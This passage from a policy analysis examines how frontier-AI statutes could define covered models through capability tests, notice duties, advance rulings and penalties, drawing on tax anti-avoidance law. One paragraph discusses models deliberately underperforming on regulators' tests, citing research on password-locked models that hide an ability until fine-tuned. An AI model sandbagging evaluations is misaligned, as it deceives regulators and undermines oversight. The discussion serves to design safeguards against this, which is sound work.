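As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation of a model below the threshold, so it is unknown how it would weigh the seven criteria. Only the criterion on business users includes a number, and a model could rank high on some criteria and low on others. This flexibility would help the Commission with an unusual case like the protein model ESM3, but it gives developers almost no way to predict whether their model would be designated.

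Because the definition of "high impact" capabilities refers to the most advanced models, the threshold rises as those models improve. A model that equals the best of 2026 may be well behind the best of 2029. Its capabilities would then no longer be "high impact", even though it could still do whatever it could in 2026 to help someone build a weapon.

### What a measurement has to specify

None of the three attempts included a way to measure equivalence. The term "equivalent" becomes usable once a statute, or a regulator acting under it, has set a reference, a scale, a margin and a date.

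The reference should be a score rather than a hypothetical model, specifically the median score of the models above the compute threshold on a given day. Using the best regulated model's score would exempt any slightly weaker model, including some that outperform most of the regulated ones. Using the lowest score would cover too many models, because someone will eventually use 10^26 operations to train a model that turns out badly, and much of the industry will match it.

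The scale has to be broad. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters and solved 29 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 9 per cent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Nobody would have called the two equivalent at anything else. Indexes such as Epoch AI's therefore combine many benchmarks. They assume that each model has an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and that the share of questions a model gets right depends on the difference between them. In a simple invented version:

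share correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × (ability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145, a model with an ability of 150 gets 62 per cent of the questions right and a model with an ability of 148 gets 57 per cent. Researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties together by choosing the values that best fit all the scores they have.

The margin is how far a model can fall below the reference and still count as equivalent. It is a policy choice, separate from measurement error. A legislature that worries about models "nearly as capable" should choose a margin openly, because otherwise a regulator will be tempted to derive one from the statistics.

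The date matters because models and references both change. A developer may update a model every few weeks, so the rule should require a test at release and after any major update. It should also specify how much compute the model may use to answer. A model will score higher with a hundred attempts at each question than with one, and if a developer has shifted compute from training to inference, its model will look weak when the regulator tests only the setting that uses the least compute. Testing at the strongest setting the developer offers customers would reveal some of the capability that this shift would otherwise hide.

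### A candidate at 148

Suppose the reference score is 150. A regulator tests a candidate model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and measures its ability at 148, plus or minus 3. That error is realistic for a benchmark of 200 questions, where luck alone moves a score of 57 per cent by about 7 percentage points either way. Near that score, each point of ability corresponds to about 2.4 percentage points.

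The candidate's true ability is therefore probably between 145 and 151. If the rule has no margin, whether the statute covers the candidate depends on which of those numbers the rule compares with 150.

| Rule | Number compared with 150 | Does it catch the candidate? | Lowest measured score it catches | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 148 | No | 150 | Public and developers about equally |
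| Lower bound | 145 | No | 153 | The public |
| Upper bound | 151 | Yes | 147 | The developer |

Only an upper-bound rule would cover the candidate. If the range of 3 either way is a 95 per cent range and the errors are normally distributed, the candidate has about one chance in ten of being as capable as the reference. An upper-bound rule would therefore regulate about nine models like this one unnecessarily for each one it regulated correctly. A lower-bound rule would leave a model measured at 152 unregulated, even though it has about nine chances in ten of matching or beating the reference.

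The rules also affect how the developer behaves during testing. Under a lower-bound rule, the developer benefits from an imprecise result, so it has a reason to limit the regulator's access and offer few test runs. An upper-bound rule gives it a reason to help, because an imprecise result hurts it.

This suggests using the upper bound as a presumption that the candidate's developer can rebut. The developer could ask for a larger test, and four times as many questions would halve the error to 1.5. If the estimate stayed at 148, the range would run from 146.5 to 149.5 and the presumption would end. If the estimate rose to 149, the range would reach 150.5 and the developer would keep its duties. The developer knows the model best and can most easily pay for the extra questions, which cost very little compared with a training run.

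The nine unnecessary cases matter more when the duties are heavier. Publishing a safety framework is a modest burden for a developer whose model turns out to be slightly below the threshold. If the statute made developers wait for a licence, using the point estimate would be fairer.

A margin can change the result on the same evidence. If the legislature counted models up to 3 points weaker as equivalent, the line would be 147, and the candidate would also be covered under a test that uses the point estimate, but still not under one that uses the lower bound of 145. The reference has its own measurement error. If that is also 3 either way, the error in the difference between the two models is about 4.2 (the square root of 3² + 3²). Fixing the reference as a published number removes this extra uncertainty from individual cases.

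### Objections and replies

**Developers cannot know the result before training.** The California Chamber of Commerce, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called SB 1047 a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to claim the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities before training the model, but could assess the model only by training it. A capability trigger would create the same difficulty if its duties began before training, but they can begin later. It makes sense to require a framework or a risk assessment once the model exists, provided the developer has a few weeks to publish it, and the compute threshold can continue to govern what happens earlier. But duties during training, such as protecting the unreleased parameters from theft, would arrive too late for a model that only the capability trigger covers. I don't see a way to avoid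 this without bringing the catch-22 back.

**Benchmarks become less useful over time.** A test stops separating models once they all do well on it. In the formula above, a model 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty gets 95 per cent and a model 40 points above it gets 98 per cent, so a large gap in ability changes the score by only three percentage points. Questions also leak into training data. American export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the government defined supercomputers by their theoretical speed, had to raise the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up, and eventually found that the measure itself no longer meant much.

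An index ages better than a single test. The regulator can retire an old benchmark and add a harder one, running some of the same models on both so that a score of 150 means the same on the new scale as on the old one. It can also keep part of the question bank secret. To make this lawful, the statute should fix the method and let the regulator choose the tests. Maldonado proposes a similar federal arrangement, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would develop and regularly update a capability-based definition.

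**A model or its maker may underperform on purpose.** A ban on misleading the regulator covers a developer that rigs a test, but it helps less if the model holds back without the developer's knowledge, because there is nobody to accuse. Testers can respond by fine-tuning the model before they measure it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered it. Early drafts of SB 1047 had suitable wording for this, since they counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The industry coalition objected that this judged a model by what others could make it do, but that is reasonable for a model whose parameters anyone can download.

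Fine-tuning works only if the testers know which ability to look for and have access to the model's parameters. A regulator should therefore compare its test results with what customers report, and retest a model that does much better in use than it did in the test.

**Small firms will be covered.** Wiener's critics were right that coverage would spread to smaller developers. If the reference stays fixed and efficiency doubles every nine months (the faster of the two estimates cited earlier), a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^23 six years later. At a constant price for computing, its cost would fall from $100 million to about $400,000. On the slower estimate, a doubling every 16 months, it would fall to a little over $4 million. A fixed capability trigger would by then cover many start-ups and some university laboratories.

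A size floor solves most of this if it is based on the developer's total spending on AI, counted together with that of the companies it controls or that control it. The floors in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act used the cost of training the model, so they would miss models that fall below the compute threshold because they are cheap to train. A floor based on total spending would exempt the university but still cover the well-funded laboratory that has found a cheaper method.

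The reference score can also rise. Mowshowitz defended the exemption that the Assembly committee abolished, arguing that a developer whose model was no more capable than ones already shown to be safe only had to say so. A capability trigger could use the same idea to release models because they had become harmless, whereas the European definition releases them merely because more capable models now exist.

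### Wording for a capability trigger

> (a) A general-purpose model is presumed to be a frontier model if the upper end of its measured range on the capability index reaches the reference score, regardless of its training compute or its developer's purpose. (b) The agency must publish the method and the reference score before it tests any model under this section, and must test each model at the strongest setting its developer offers. It may raise the reference score if it finds that the duties in this Act are no longer needed for models at the old score. (c) The presumption ends if further testing puts the upper end of the range below the reference score, or if the developer shows that the model is no more capable than one the agency has found not to pose a serious risk. (d) This section does not apply to a developer that, together with its affiliates, has spent less than $20 million on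 AI development in the past three years. (e) Duties under this section begin 60 days after the agency notifies the developer of the result.

Under this draft, the developer of the 148 model would receive a notice and have 60 days to either prepare its documents or pay for a larger test. The agency would not need to know whether the model's capability came from better data, a rival's outputs or a clever engineer, so it would avoid the problem of proof that New York's clause created.

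The $20 million threshold in part (d) is a guess, and developers could try to evade it too. A developer might stay below it by having someone else pay for the computing, so a drafter should count spending the way the consolidation clause counts revenue and value free computing at market prices. Raising the threshold protects more small firms but leaves a larger number of capable models uncovered.

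Some models would still fall outside the rule. A group that spends $2 million distilling a strong model and publishes the parameters would be below the floor, even though the result could be as capable as the reference. Removing the floor would subject every hobbyist whose model scores near the reference to duties designed for companies with legal departments. If legislators are worried mainly about what such a model could do in biology or hacking, a narrower rule would probably serve them better than broadening the definition of a frontier model. It would have no floor, require testing for those abilities alone, and impose a single duty to report the result.

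## Set disclosure duties, advance rulings and penalties

A regulator can act against a split training run or a sham transfer only if it learns of it, and a private sale of a half-trained model leaves little public trace. Tax authorities had the same problem with schemes that looked ordinary on a tax return, so since the early 2000s several governments have required taxpayers or their advisers to report certain kinds of transactions, including ones that may be lawful.

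### Three reporting systems

In the United States, anyone who takes part in a "reportable transaction" must attach a disclosure statement, Form 8886, to their tax return. Some transactions are reportable because the IRS has named them, either as known avoidance ("listed transactions") or as suspicious ("transactions of interest"). Others are reportable because they have a warning sign, such as an unusually large loss or an adviser who insisted on secrecy. Advisers who earn more than a set amount from these transactions must also file a form. In January 2025 the Treasury named certain small captive insurance arrangements, the kind at issue in *Patel*, as reportable (KPMG, 2025).

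A taxpayer who fails to file a required disclosure generally owes 75 per cent of the tax saved, according to Freeman Law's *What are Tax Shelter Penalties?* The tax code caps this penalty at $200,000 for a company, even for a listed transaction. But the penalty applies even if the transaction is lawful, so the IRS can collect it without showing that the transaction lacks substance.

Most of the forms are of little use. In 2011 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted about 90,000 forms for 2009. More than 98 per cent concerned large losses, most of which the IRS did not regard as avoidance, and only 1,293 concerned listed transactions. The total had risen sharply since 2008 because a weak economy produced more losses. The IRS checked for completeness about a tenth of the forms it received over four years, and wrote to 177 taxpayers. It later decided that 111 of them had no disclosure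 problem.

Britain puts the main duty to disclose tax schemes on promoters, the firms that design and sell them. Under rules introduced in 2004, a promoter must describe a scheme to HMRC within five days of first marketing it. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which each user must put on their tax return. The features that trigger a report, called hallmarks, are often hypothetical. One is met if a promoter could charge a premium fee for the idea, which is a good sign that it saves more tax than ordinary advice would.

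HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes* (2020) shows that disclosures peaked at 607 in 2005–06 and fell to 9 in 2014–15. Disclosures probably fell partly because HMRC used them to get loopholes closed. The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* credited the disclosure system with reducing opportunities for avoidance but found no evidence that people were using avoidance schemes less.

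From 2014, HMRC could demand the disputed tax from users of a notifiable scheme before a court had ruled. About as many people as before went on using schemes, so HMRC believes this power caused the last part of the fall in disclosures. Parliament later let HMRC assign numbers to schemes it suspects should have been disclosed. By September 2022 HMRC had done so for 19 schemes, according to Ross Martin's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK 2020-21*.

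The EU's system, DAC6, covers cross-border arrangements. Tax advisers, accountants and other intermediaries must report an arrangement if it has a hallmark. Some hallmarks count only if a tax advantage was one of the arrangement's main benefits. National tax offices then share the reports through a central database. By the end of 2023 they had shared more than 53,000 reports, about half of them from Germany.

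The European Court of Auditors (2024) visited five countries and sampled 50 reports that concerned them. Tax offices had used only eight. None of the five countries had fined anyone for failing to report. The standard form had no compulsory field for naming the non-EU countries involved, which may be what a tax office most wants to know. The Netherlands had the most promising approach. Since 2023 its software has scored each report on features such as the size of the deal, and a dedicated team reads the highest-scoring ones.

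Tax offices and businesses agree that DAC6 is the hardest part of the EU's information-sharing rules to apply, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025). The Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026) estimates that DAC6 costs businesses up to €340 million a year. The proposal would delete the most generic hallmarks, exempt most large groups that already pay the EU's minimum tax, and give intermediaries 90 days to report instead of 30.

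### A penalty that disclosure halves

American law also rewards disclosure through the penalty for transactions without economic substance. A taxpayer who loses such a case pays the tax owed with interest, plus a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpayment, or 40 per cent if it did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. A taxpayer can escape many other tax penalties by showing that it relied in good faith on a competent adviser. Congress ruled out that defence here, so a favourable opinion from a law firm does not protect the taxpayer from the penalty.

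*Patel v. Commr* was the U.S. Tax Court's first opinion on what counts as adequate disclosure under this rule. The return, or a statement attached to it, must let the IRS identify the potential controversy. The court wrote that a taxpayer can leave out minor details, but that a subtle clue is not enough. Patel's returns for 2014 and 2015 did not reveal that money flowed from him through intermediaries to himself and his family, or how the premiums were calculated, so the court upheld the 40 per cent rate for both years. On the 2014 understatement of $484,420, that raises the penalty from about $97,000 to about $194,000. Tax Controversy 360's *IRS roundup* (2026) reports that the court reached the same result in March 2026 in another captive insurance case, where the taxpayers had reported only an "insurance" deduction.

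National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025) reads *Patel* as requiring disclosure when the taxpayer files the return. The tax code seems to allow slightly more time, since a taxpayer can also disclose in an amended return filed before the IRS first makes contact about an audit. Either way, the taxpayer must disclose before that contact.

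### Why the IRS will not rule in advance

A company planning a transaction can often ask the IRS for a private letter ruling on how the tax code applies. The company can rely on the ruling if it described the facts accurately. But in 2010, about six months after Congress codified the economic substance doctrine, the IRS announced that it would not rule on whether the doctrine is relevant to a transaction or whether a transaction satisfies it.

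The IRS publishes an annual list of subjects on which it will not rule, citing the "inherently factual nature" of many such problems. An official cannot easily tell from a letter whether a company has a substantial purpose apart from tax. Advisers might also submit one version of a scheme after another until one passed.

These concerns are reasonable, but the result is hard on honest companies, which face a vague test and a penalty without a good-faith defence, and cannot get a ruling beforehand. Canada's tax authority does rule on whether its general anti-avoidance rule would apply to a proposed transaction, so the difficulties are manageable. The IRS offers some large companies a voluntary review of transactions during the year and aims to give them certainty within 90 days of filing their return. That helps with the return, but the company has already completed the transactions by then.

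### Notices and rulings for AI developers

The EU's AI Act already requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of the provider learning that it will. This duty does not reveal developers who avoid the rules by staying below the threshold. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York will require large frontier developers to file a statement, which must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more if the developer is privately held. This could expose hidden links between companies, but only if the developer accepts that it qualifies as large.

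A notice rule for arrangements below the threshold might read:

> (a) A developer must notify the agency within 14 days of ending a training run that took the model to between 80 and 100 per cent of the compute threshold. (b) A developer must notify the agency at least 30 days before it transfers a model above 25 per cent of the threshold to a person who may train it further. (c) Each notice must state how much compute the developer originally planned to use, who will control any further training and release, and who will have access to the finished model. (d) A developer may ask the agency in advance whether it will treat the parties to an arrangement as one developer. If the agency does not answer a complete request within 30 days, it may still apply the duties in this Act, but may not seek a penalty for the arrangement described. (e) A notice is not evidence of a purpose to evade.

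Under the American statutes, part (a) would cover runs that end between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A developer could avoid the notice by stopping at 7.9 × 10^25, but by Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate, its model would make 3 or 4 per cent more prediction errors than one trained up to the 10^26 threshold. That is a large loss in accuracy to accept to avoid filing a short form. Part (b) needs an exception for models that anyone can download, since the agency can see those for itself.

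The agency would probably receive few enough notices to read them all. Very few companies train models of this size, and the triggers are measured quantities, so developers would not have to interpret anything like DAC6's main benefit test. Most notices would still concern lawful choices. The question about planned compute should help the agency identify the others, because a developer that planned 1.2 × 10^26 operations but sold the model at 9 × 10^25 would need to explain why. If the developer gives a false figure, the agency can penalise the false statement without proving that the sale was a sham.

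Advance rulings should be easier for an AI regulator to give than for the IRS, provided they concern an arrangement's effect. Developer A can show the agency its contract with the medical software firm, and the agency can see that A keeps no control over the model and no share of the income. The agency can also attach conditions to a ruling. If a start-up depends on A's money and chips, the agency might agree to treat the two companies as separate for as long as A has no say over release. It should publish its rulings without the companies' names so that others can follow them.

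Some ruling systems treat an authority's silence as approval. Under that rule, an understaffed agency could exempt a dangerous model by missing a deadline. Part (d) would therefore protect the developer from a fine if the agency missed its deadline, but the developer might still have to publish a safety framework. Part (e) responds to the British experience after 2014, when disclosing a tax scheme exposed its users to an immediate bill.

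### Correction, punishment and advisers

If the agency finds that A's transfer to firm B was a sham, it has three possible remedies, and a statute should provide for each separately.

Recharacterisation makes A the developer of the finished model, so A has to publish a safety framework and report incidents. The agency doesn't have to prove intent, and the remedy is hardly a punishment, since A only has to do what it should have done anyway. But this remedy alone would encourage A to attempt evasion, because A would escape the duties if the agency never noticed and would only perform them late if it did.

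A fine for the evasion itself changes that calculation. Like the clause modelled on the swaps rules, the fine should require proof of intent or recklessness. A developer that gave an accurate notice should not have to pay it.

The third remedy is to hold liable the people who help others evade the rules. Tax authorities pursue promoters because one promoter may sell the same scheme to hundreds of clients. GAO reported that one IRS division closed 1,466 investigations of promoters between 2006 and 2010, and that 38 per cent ended in a penalty or an injunction. Britain can fine those who enable an abusive scheme an amount equal to their fees. But penalties can be hard to collect. TaxWatch judged in *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) that HMRC was unlikely ever to collect a £1 million penalty it had charged one promoter.

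Adviser liability would do less for AI, because a scheme might have only one client. The main advisers would be lawyers, and confidentiality rules protect much of what they discuss with clients. For this reason, DAC6 lets countries excuse lawyers from reporting, though the European Court of Auditors warned that such waivers may leave some arrangements unreported. An AI statute should therefore put the duty to notify on the developer. It could reserve adviser liability for people who knowingly help conceal something, such as the friendly investor who holds B's shares in name only. A data centre that only rents out chips should not be liable.

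### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that escaping the statute saves a developer $10 million, and that the regulator detects one such arrangement in four. If the developer keeps the saving even when caught, the average cost of a penalty is a quarter of its amount:

¼ × penalty > $10 million, so penalty > $40 million

If the regulator could also take back the $10 million, a fine of more than $30 million would be enough. Tax authorities can recover unpaid tax, but a developer that released its model two months early has already made its extra sales.

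Even the American tax penalty is too low by this measure. A company that hides a $10 million tax saving and loses in court pays $14 million before interest. The IRS would have to win more than 71 per cent of the time for the scheme to lose money on average. Binance lost about twice what it had gained. A penalty of that size would deter only a company that expected regulators to catch it more than half the time.

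Penalty caps in AI law vary widely. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a disclosure statement. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies these caps to a developer with $2 billion in revenue that commits one violation and saves $10 million.

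| Law | Highest fine | Detection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | None is high enough |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | None is high enough |
| EU AI Act | $60 million | More than one in six |

A developer that escapes a whole statute will usually commit several violations, such as publishing no framework and reporting no incidents. But the fines would exceed $40 million only if California proved 41 violations or New York proved 15, and a court imposed the maximum for each. SB 53's penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller developer like B that ignores its duties under the law.

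The American caps look more adequate if avoidance saves only the roughly $500,000 in compliance costs that Yew and colleagues cited. The penalty then has to exceed $2 million, which takes three violations in California or two in New York. The caps may therefore be high enough for laws that mainly require publication. A licensing law would need much higher caps, because a developer that avoided it could release its model months earlier.

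A duty to give notice makes detection more likely, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter. If the regulator caught four arrangements in five, the penalty would need to be just over $12.5 million. But developers also need a reason to give notice. With a $1 million fine and a one-in-four chance of detection, hiding the arrangement costs $250,000 on average. A developer that thinks only about money would therefore give notice only if it thought the chance of losing the $10 million by doing so was below 2.5 per cent. A $40 million fine would raise the average cost of hiding to $10 million, which is the most that giving notice could cost.

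A drafter could keep low penalty caps for late or incomplete documents and set a separate cap for concealed arrangements. That cap might be 3 per cent of the group's revenue or 40 per cent of the cost of the training run, whichever is higher. For a $100 million run, the cost-based figure is $40 million. This figure would also work against a well-funded developer that has no revenue yet.

Damage to a company's reputation adds to the deterrent effect of these fines. If a published finding of evasion cost a developer 1 per cent of its $2 billion in revenue, the developer would lose $20 million, half the amount needed for deterrence. The effect is strongest for companies that sell to cautious customers such as banks and hospitals. A shell company like B has no reputation to lose, so the finding should name A. Companies probably lose much less business when they avoid rules openly. Nvidia's redesigned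 chips, for example, did its business no obvious harm.

Injunctions can cost a developer far more than capped fines. If a model earns $20 million a month in profit and a court stops its sale for three months, the developer loses $60 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected loss is $15 million, which is still more than the saving. GAO noted that an injunction clearly works when it stops a promoter from selling a scheme, while tax experts doubted that penalties deter people who are willing to risk them. An injunction also partly solves the problem of late correction, because a court can keep the model off the market until the developer has done its safety work.

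The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines, though California's attorney general might seek an injunction under the state's general unfair competition law. An AI statute should expressly give courts this power and let them limit an order to new customers, so that a hospital already using the model does not suddenly lose it. An injunction would achieve little for a model whose parameters are already public, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it.

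## Count the cost of enforcement and the legal limits

Fines and injunctions deter developers only if somebody enforces them. Tax and finance regulators have rarely used their broadest anti-avoidance powers. The reasons matter to drafters of AI laws, because the teams that enforce AI laws have fewer people and less experience than those regulators.

### The doctrine the IRS hardly used

The IRS does not publish how often it asserts the economic substance penalty. *Economic Substance Doctrine, Penalty Lie In Wait For Taxpayers* (Gavioli, 2025) described use of the penalty as still rare. *Longstanding Questions on Economic Substance Penalties Resurface Amidst Rising Tide of Cases* (Hani and Tebbs, 2024) counted fewer than 15 court decisions on section 7701(o) by June 2024, more than 14 years after Congress enacted it.

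Delay explains part of this, since the section covers only transactions after March 2010 and a tax dispute takes years to reach a judge. But the IRS also restricted its own staff. Under a directive of July 2011, an agent who wanted to use the doctrine against a large company had to review 18 factors that counted against using it. The agent then had to answer seven questions, any of which could rule out using the doctrine, and get a senior executive's approval.

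IRS agents told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration that this made the doctrine almost impossible to use (*The IRS Faces Challenges to Address Tax Avoidance Strategies*, 2024). An IRS employee had given the inspector general a list of 23 multinationals that allegedly used a foreign trust with no business purpose. Fourteen audit teams knew about the trusts and 11 considered them, but the IRS did not specifically address their economic substance. Three teams instead challenged the prices that the related companies charged each other. IRS managers defended that method, which led to an average proposed adjustment of $219 million, compared with $56 million for the division's other adjustments. The inspector general did not judge whether any of the companies had done anything wrong.

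In April 2022 the IRS stopped requiring executive approval. An agent now needs only a supervisor's approval, but must consult a lawyer if the case is novel, significant or expensive. One official explained that the IRS had required executive approval because it was unfamiliar with the doctrine, according to EY's *US IRS will consider applying the economic substance doctrine*. Managers told the inspector general that they had since gained experience. In the memorandum announcing the change, the IRS also said that the change brought this penalty into line with others, as the National Law Review reports.

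ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the IRS's original directive met several requests from a 66-page letter by corporate tax lawyers and copied three of the letter's sentences. Those sentences only describe the statute, so the copying is weak evidence of influence. The match between the lawyers' requests and the directive's restrictions is better evidence. One of the lawyers wrote that the industry "could not have written a more favorable set of audit guidelines". The inspector general found no preferential treatment of large companies.

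IRS managers also said they had wanted so many layers of review partly because of the penalty, which allows no good-faith defence. A harsh automatic penalty can therefore make an agency reluctant to use the underlying rule, which is another reason for an AI statute to keep recharacterisation separate from the fine.

The IRS has used the doctrine more since 2022, but it has lost staff. *Leaving Billions on the Table* (Gardner, 2025) described an exodus of its lawyers from corporate avoidance cases. Gavioli reports that in several cases in 2025 the agency's lawyers gave up the penalty during litigation because of procedural mistakes or new facts. CFO Brew's *IRS examines a tiny percentage of large partnership tax returns* (2026) reports that the IRS examined less than 0.1 per cent of large partnerships' returns for 2023, down from 2.7 per cent for 2011. If it chose returns at random, the expected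 tax and penalty on a hidden $10 million tax saving would be less than $14,000, even at the 40 per cent penalty rate. The IRS does not choose at random, but the penalty rate matters less than the chance of an audit.

### Nineteen opinions and one evasion case

Britain's advisory panel had published 19 opinions by June 2022, and had published between two and six in each of the previous few years, according to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022). At least 80 per cent concerned contrived ways of paying employees or directors. The panel may have given more opinions, because HMRC does not publish one if it would identify the taxpayer.

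HMRC won every referral until its *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 26 April 2022* (2022), in which the panel found it reasonable to repay a shareholder's loan through transactions between group companies. Tax Journal's *Reasonable to avoid s 455 but is it an unreasonable charge* describes it as the first opinion in a taxpayer's favour in nearly two dozen. The panel still issues opinions, and HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) concerns another scheme for disguising pay.

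A single opinion can settle many cases. By 2021 HMRC had sent more than 3,700 notices applying the panel's opinions to users of similar schemes, about 200 for each published opinion. An AI panel could not spread its costs this way, because a scheme to divide a training run might have only one user. Tax Adviser also complained that so many similar opinions give honest taxpayers little guidance on less obvious cases. An AI panel would see a wider range of cases if it accepted questions from developers as well as referrals from the regulator.

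The CFTC has used its prohibition on wilful evasion even less. It appears to have announced only one case in 14 years, against Binance. The low number may partly reflect deterrence and the agency's success with ordinary registration rules.

### What consolidation cost

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for what FIN 46(R) and FAS 167 cost companies and their auditors. The best evidence of a high cost is that FASB later exempted some of the companies it had covered. In early 2010, just as FAS 167 took effect, FASB postponed the new test for many investment funds. A fund manager has power over a fund and earns fees from it, so the test might have put investors' money on the manager's balance sheet.

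In 2014 FASB let private companies ignore the consolidation rules for certain leases. The owner of a small manufacturer often holds the factory building in a separate company, for tax, inheritance or liability reasons, and rents it to the business. If the manufacturer guaranteed the building's mortgage, it might have to pay an accountant to work out whether its accounts had to include the building company's, even though the owner was hiding nothing. Lenders told FASB that they did not find the combined accounts useful.

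An AI consolidation clause would affect far fewer companies, since only corporate groups near the revenue or compute threshold would need the analysis. The cost would fall mainly on large technology companies with many investments and joint ventures, and on the start-ups that have to send them figures.

### A case lasts longer than a model

Liberty Global completed its sale in December 2018 and claimed a refund in 2020. The trial court ruled in October 2023, and the appeals court in April 2026. At the time of the sale, the best-known language models had a few hundred million parameters and struggled to write a coherent page. By April 2026, Anthropic was restricting access to a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

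Individual models do not stay on the market long either. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its API that July. If a court took as long as the one in *Liberty Global*, it would rule years after the model was gone.

| Case | Starting point | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Global | Sale, December 2018 | Appeal ruling, April 2026 | 7 years 4 months |
| Binance | First derivatives, 2019 | Settlement, November 2023 | About 4 years |
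| Canon and Toshiba | Purchase, March 2016 | Settlement and EU fine, June 2019 | 3 years 3 months |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Hiring, March 2024 | British ruling that it was a merger, September 2024 | 6 months |
| Apple's Safari | Notification, July 2023 | Designation as a gatekeeper service, September 2023 | 2 months |

The comparison is rough because the first three include time before the authorities knew what had happened. But the two fastest cases share features that an AI statute could copy. In both, the regulator had a legal deadline and did not have to prove why the company had acted. Apple also had to supply the figures itself.

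Earlier contact with the regulator shortens reviews but doesn't necessarily reduce the work. The inspector general found that the IRS programme that reviews large companies' transactions during the year closed its audits eight months sooner than ordinary ones, but staff spent about as many hours on each. An AI agency that gives advance rulings should therefore expect faster answers but not lower staffing needs.

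### Duties while the case is pending

A regulator could apply some duties provisionally while it investigates. The test for doing so has to be fairly easy to meet, or the regulator will not use the power. The European Commission can order interim measures in competition cases only if it shows a probable infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. In 2019 it used this power for the first time in 18 years.

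Provisional measures can also harm a company that later wins in court. In 2021 the Commission reviewed the purchase of Grail, which develops cancer tests, by the gene-sequencing company Illumina. Grail had no revenue in Europe and the deal fell below every EU and national merger threshold, but the Commission had encouraged member states to refer such deals to it. It ordered the companies to operate separately while it decided, then prohibited the deal and fined Illumina €432 million for completing it before the decision. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction to review the deal. The fine lapsed, but Illumina had given up Grail three months earlier, partly because American regulators also opposed the deal.

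Provisional duties for AI developers should therefore be ones that a regulator can reverse cheaply:

> (a) While the agency decides whether a person owes duties under this Act, it may order that person to keep all training records, report safety incidents and file a safety framework in confidence, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the person owes those duties. (b) The order ends after 90 days unless a court extends it. (c) Only a court may stop the release or sale of a model.

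The framework is confidential at this stage because publication can't be undone. Part (c) reflects the difference in cost between full compliance and a halt in sales. On the figures used earlier, full compliance costs about $500,000, while a three-month halt costs a successful developer $60 million. If the agency made ten orders a year under part (a) and half were mistaken, the five innocent developers would lose at most $2.5 million in total, compared with $300 million if the agency had halted their sales instead.

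The same approach works for capability. A regulator could provisionally designate a model based on a quick test and lift the designation if a larger test gives a lower score. The capability clause drafted earlier gives the developer 60 days before its duties begin, and a provisional order could require incident reports during that time.

### Do anti-avoidance rules change behaviour?

The clearest evidence comes from rules on "thin capitalisation". A multinational can lend money to its subsidiary in a high-tax country, and the subsidiary deducts the interest from its taxable profit there. Many countries therefore limit the deduction once the subsidiary has borrowed too much relative to its assets or equity.

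*Thin Capitalization Rules and Multinational Firm Capital Structure* (2014), by Jennifer Blouin and three co-authors, compares these limits in 54 countries between 1982 and 2004 with confidential data on the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The effects were modest. Limits on borrowing from the parent reduced the ratio of that borrowing to equity by 6.3 per cent on average, and limits on total debt reduced the ratio of debt to assets by 1.9 per cent. The reductions were larger where the limit applied automatically than where tax officials had discretion, which favours counting rules over tests of purpose. But countries did not adopt their rules at random, so some of the difference may come from other features of their tax systems.

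Disclosure rules can change what companies report without changing their conduct. Since 2010 the IRS has required large companies to describe on their tax returns any tax position for which they hold a reserve in their accounts in case the position is disallowed. In a 2017 article in *The Accounting Review*, Erin Towery compared companies' confidential tax returns with their published accounts. After the rule began, companies reported smaller reserves but claimed no fewer tax benefits. Some had apparently changed the accounting entry that triggered the disclosure.

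If a notice requires an AI developer to report how much compute it originally planned to use, the developer could respond in the same way and stop writing such plans down. This is a reason to base the duty to notify on operations performed, as the draft in the previous section does, and to treat the planned figure only as supporting evidence. Neither study measures the effect of a broad standard like section 7701(o), and the evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. ICIJ found that PwC and Deloitte had written contracts disclaiming responsibility for the new penalty, so advisers at least noticed it. But one of the tax lawyers behind the 66-page letter wrote in 2018 that the doctrine arguably no longer deterred taxpayers, because they knew the IRS was unlikely to raise it.

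### The case for standards and the cost of uncertainty

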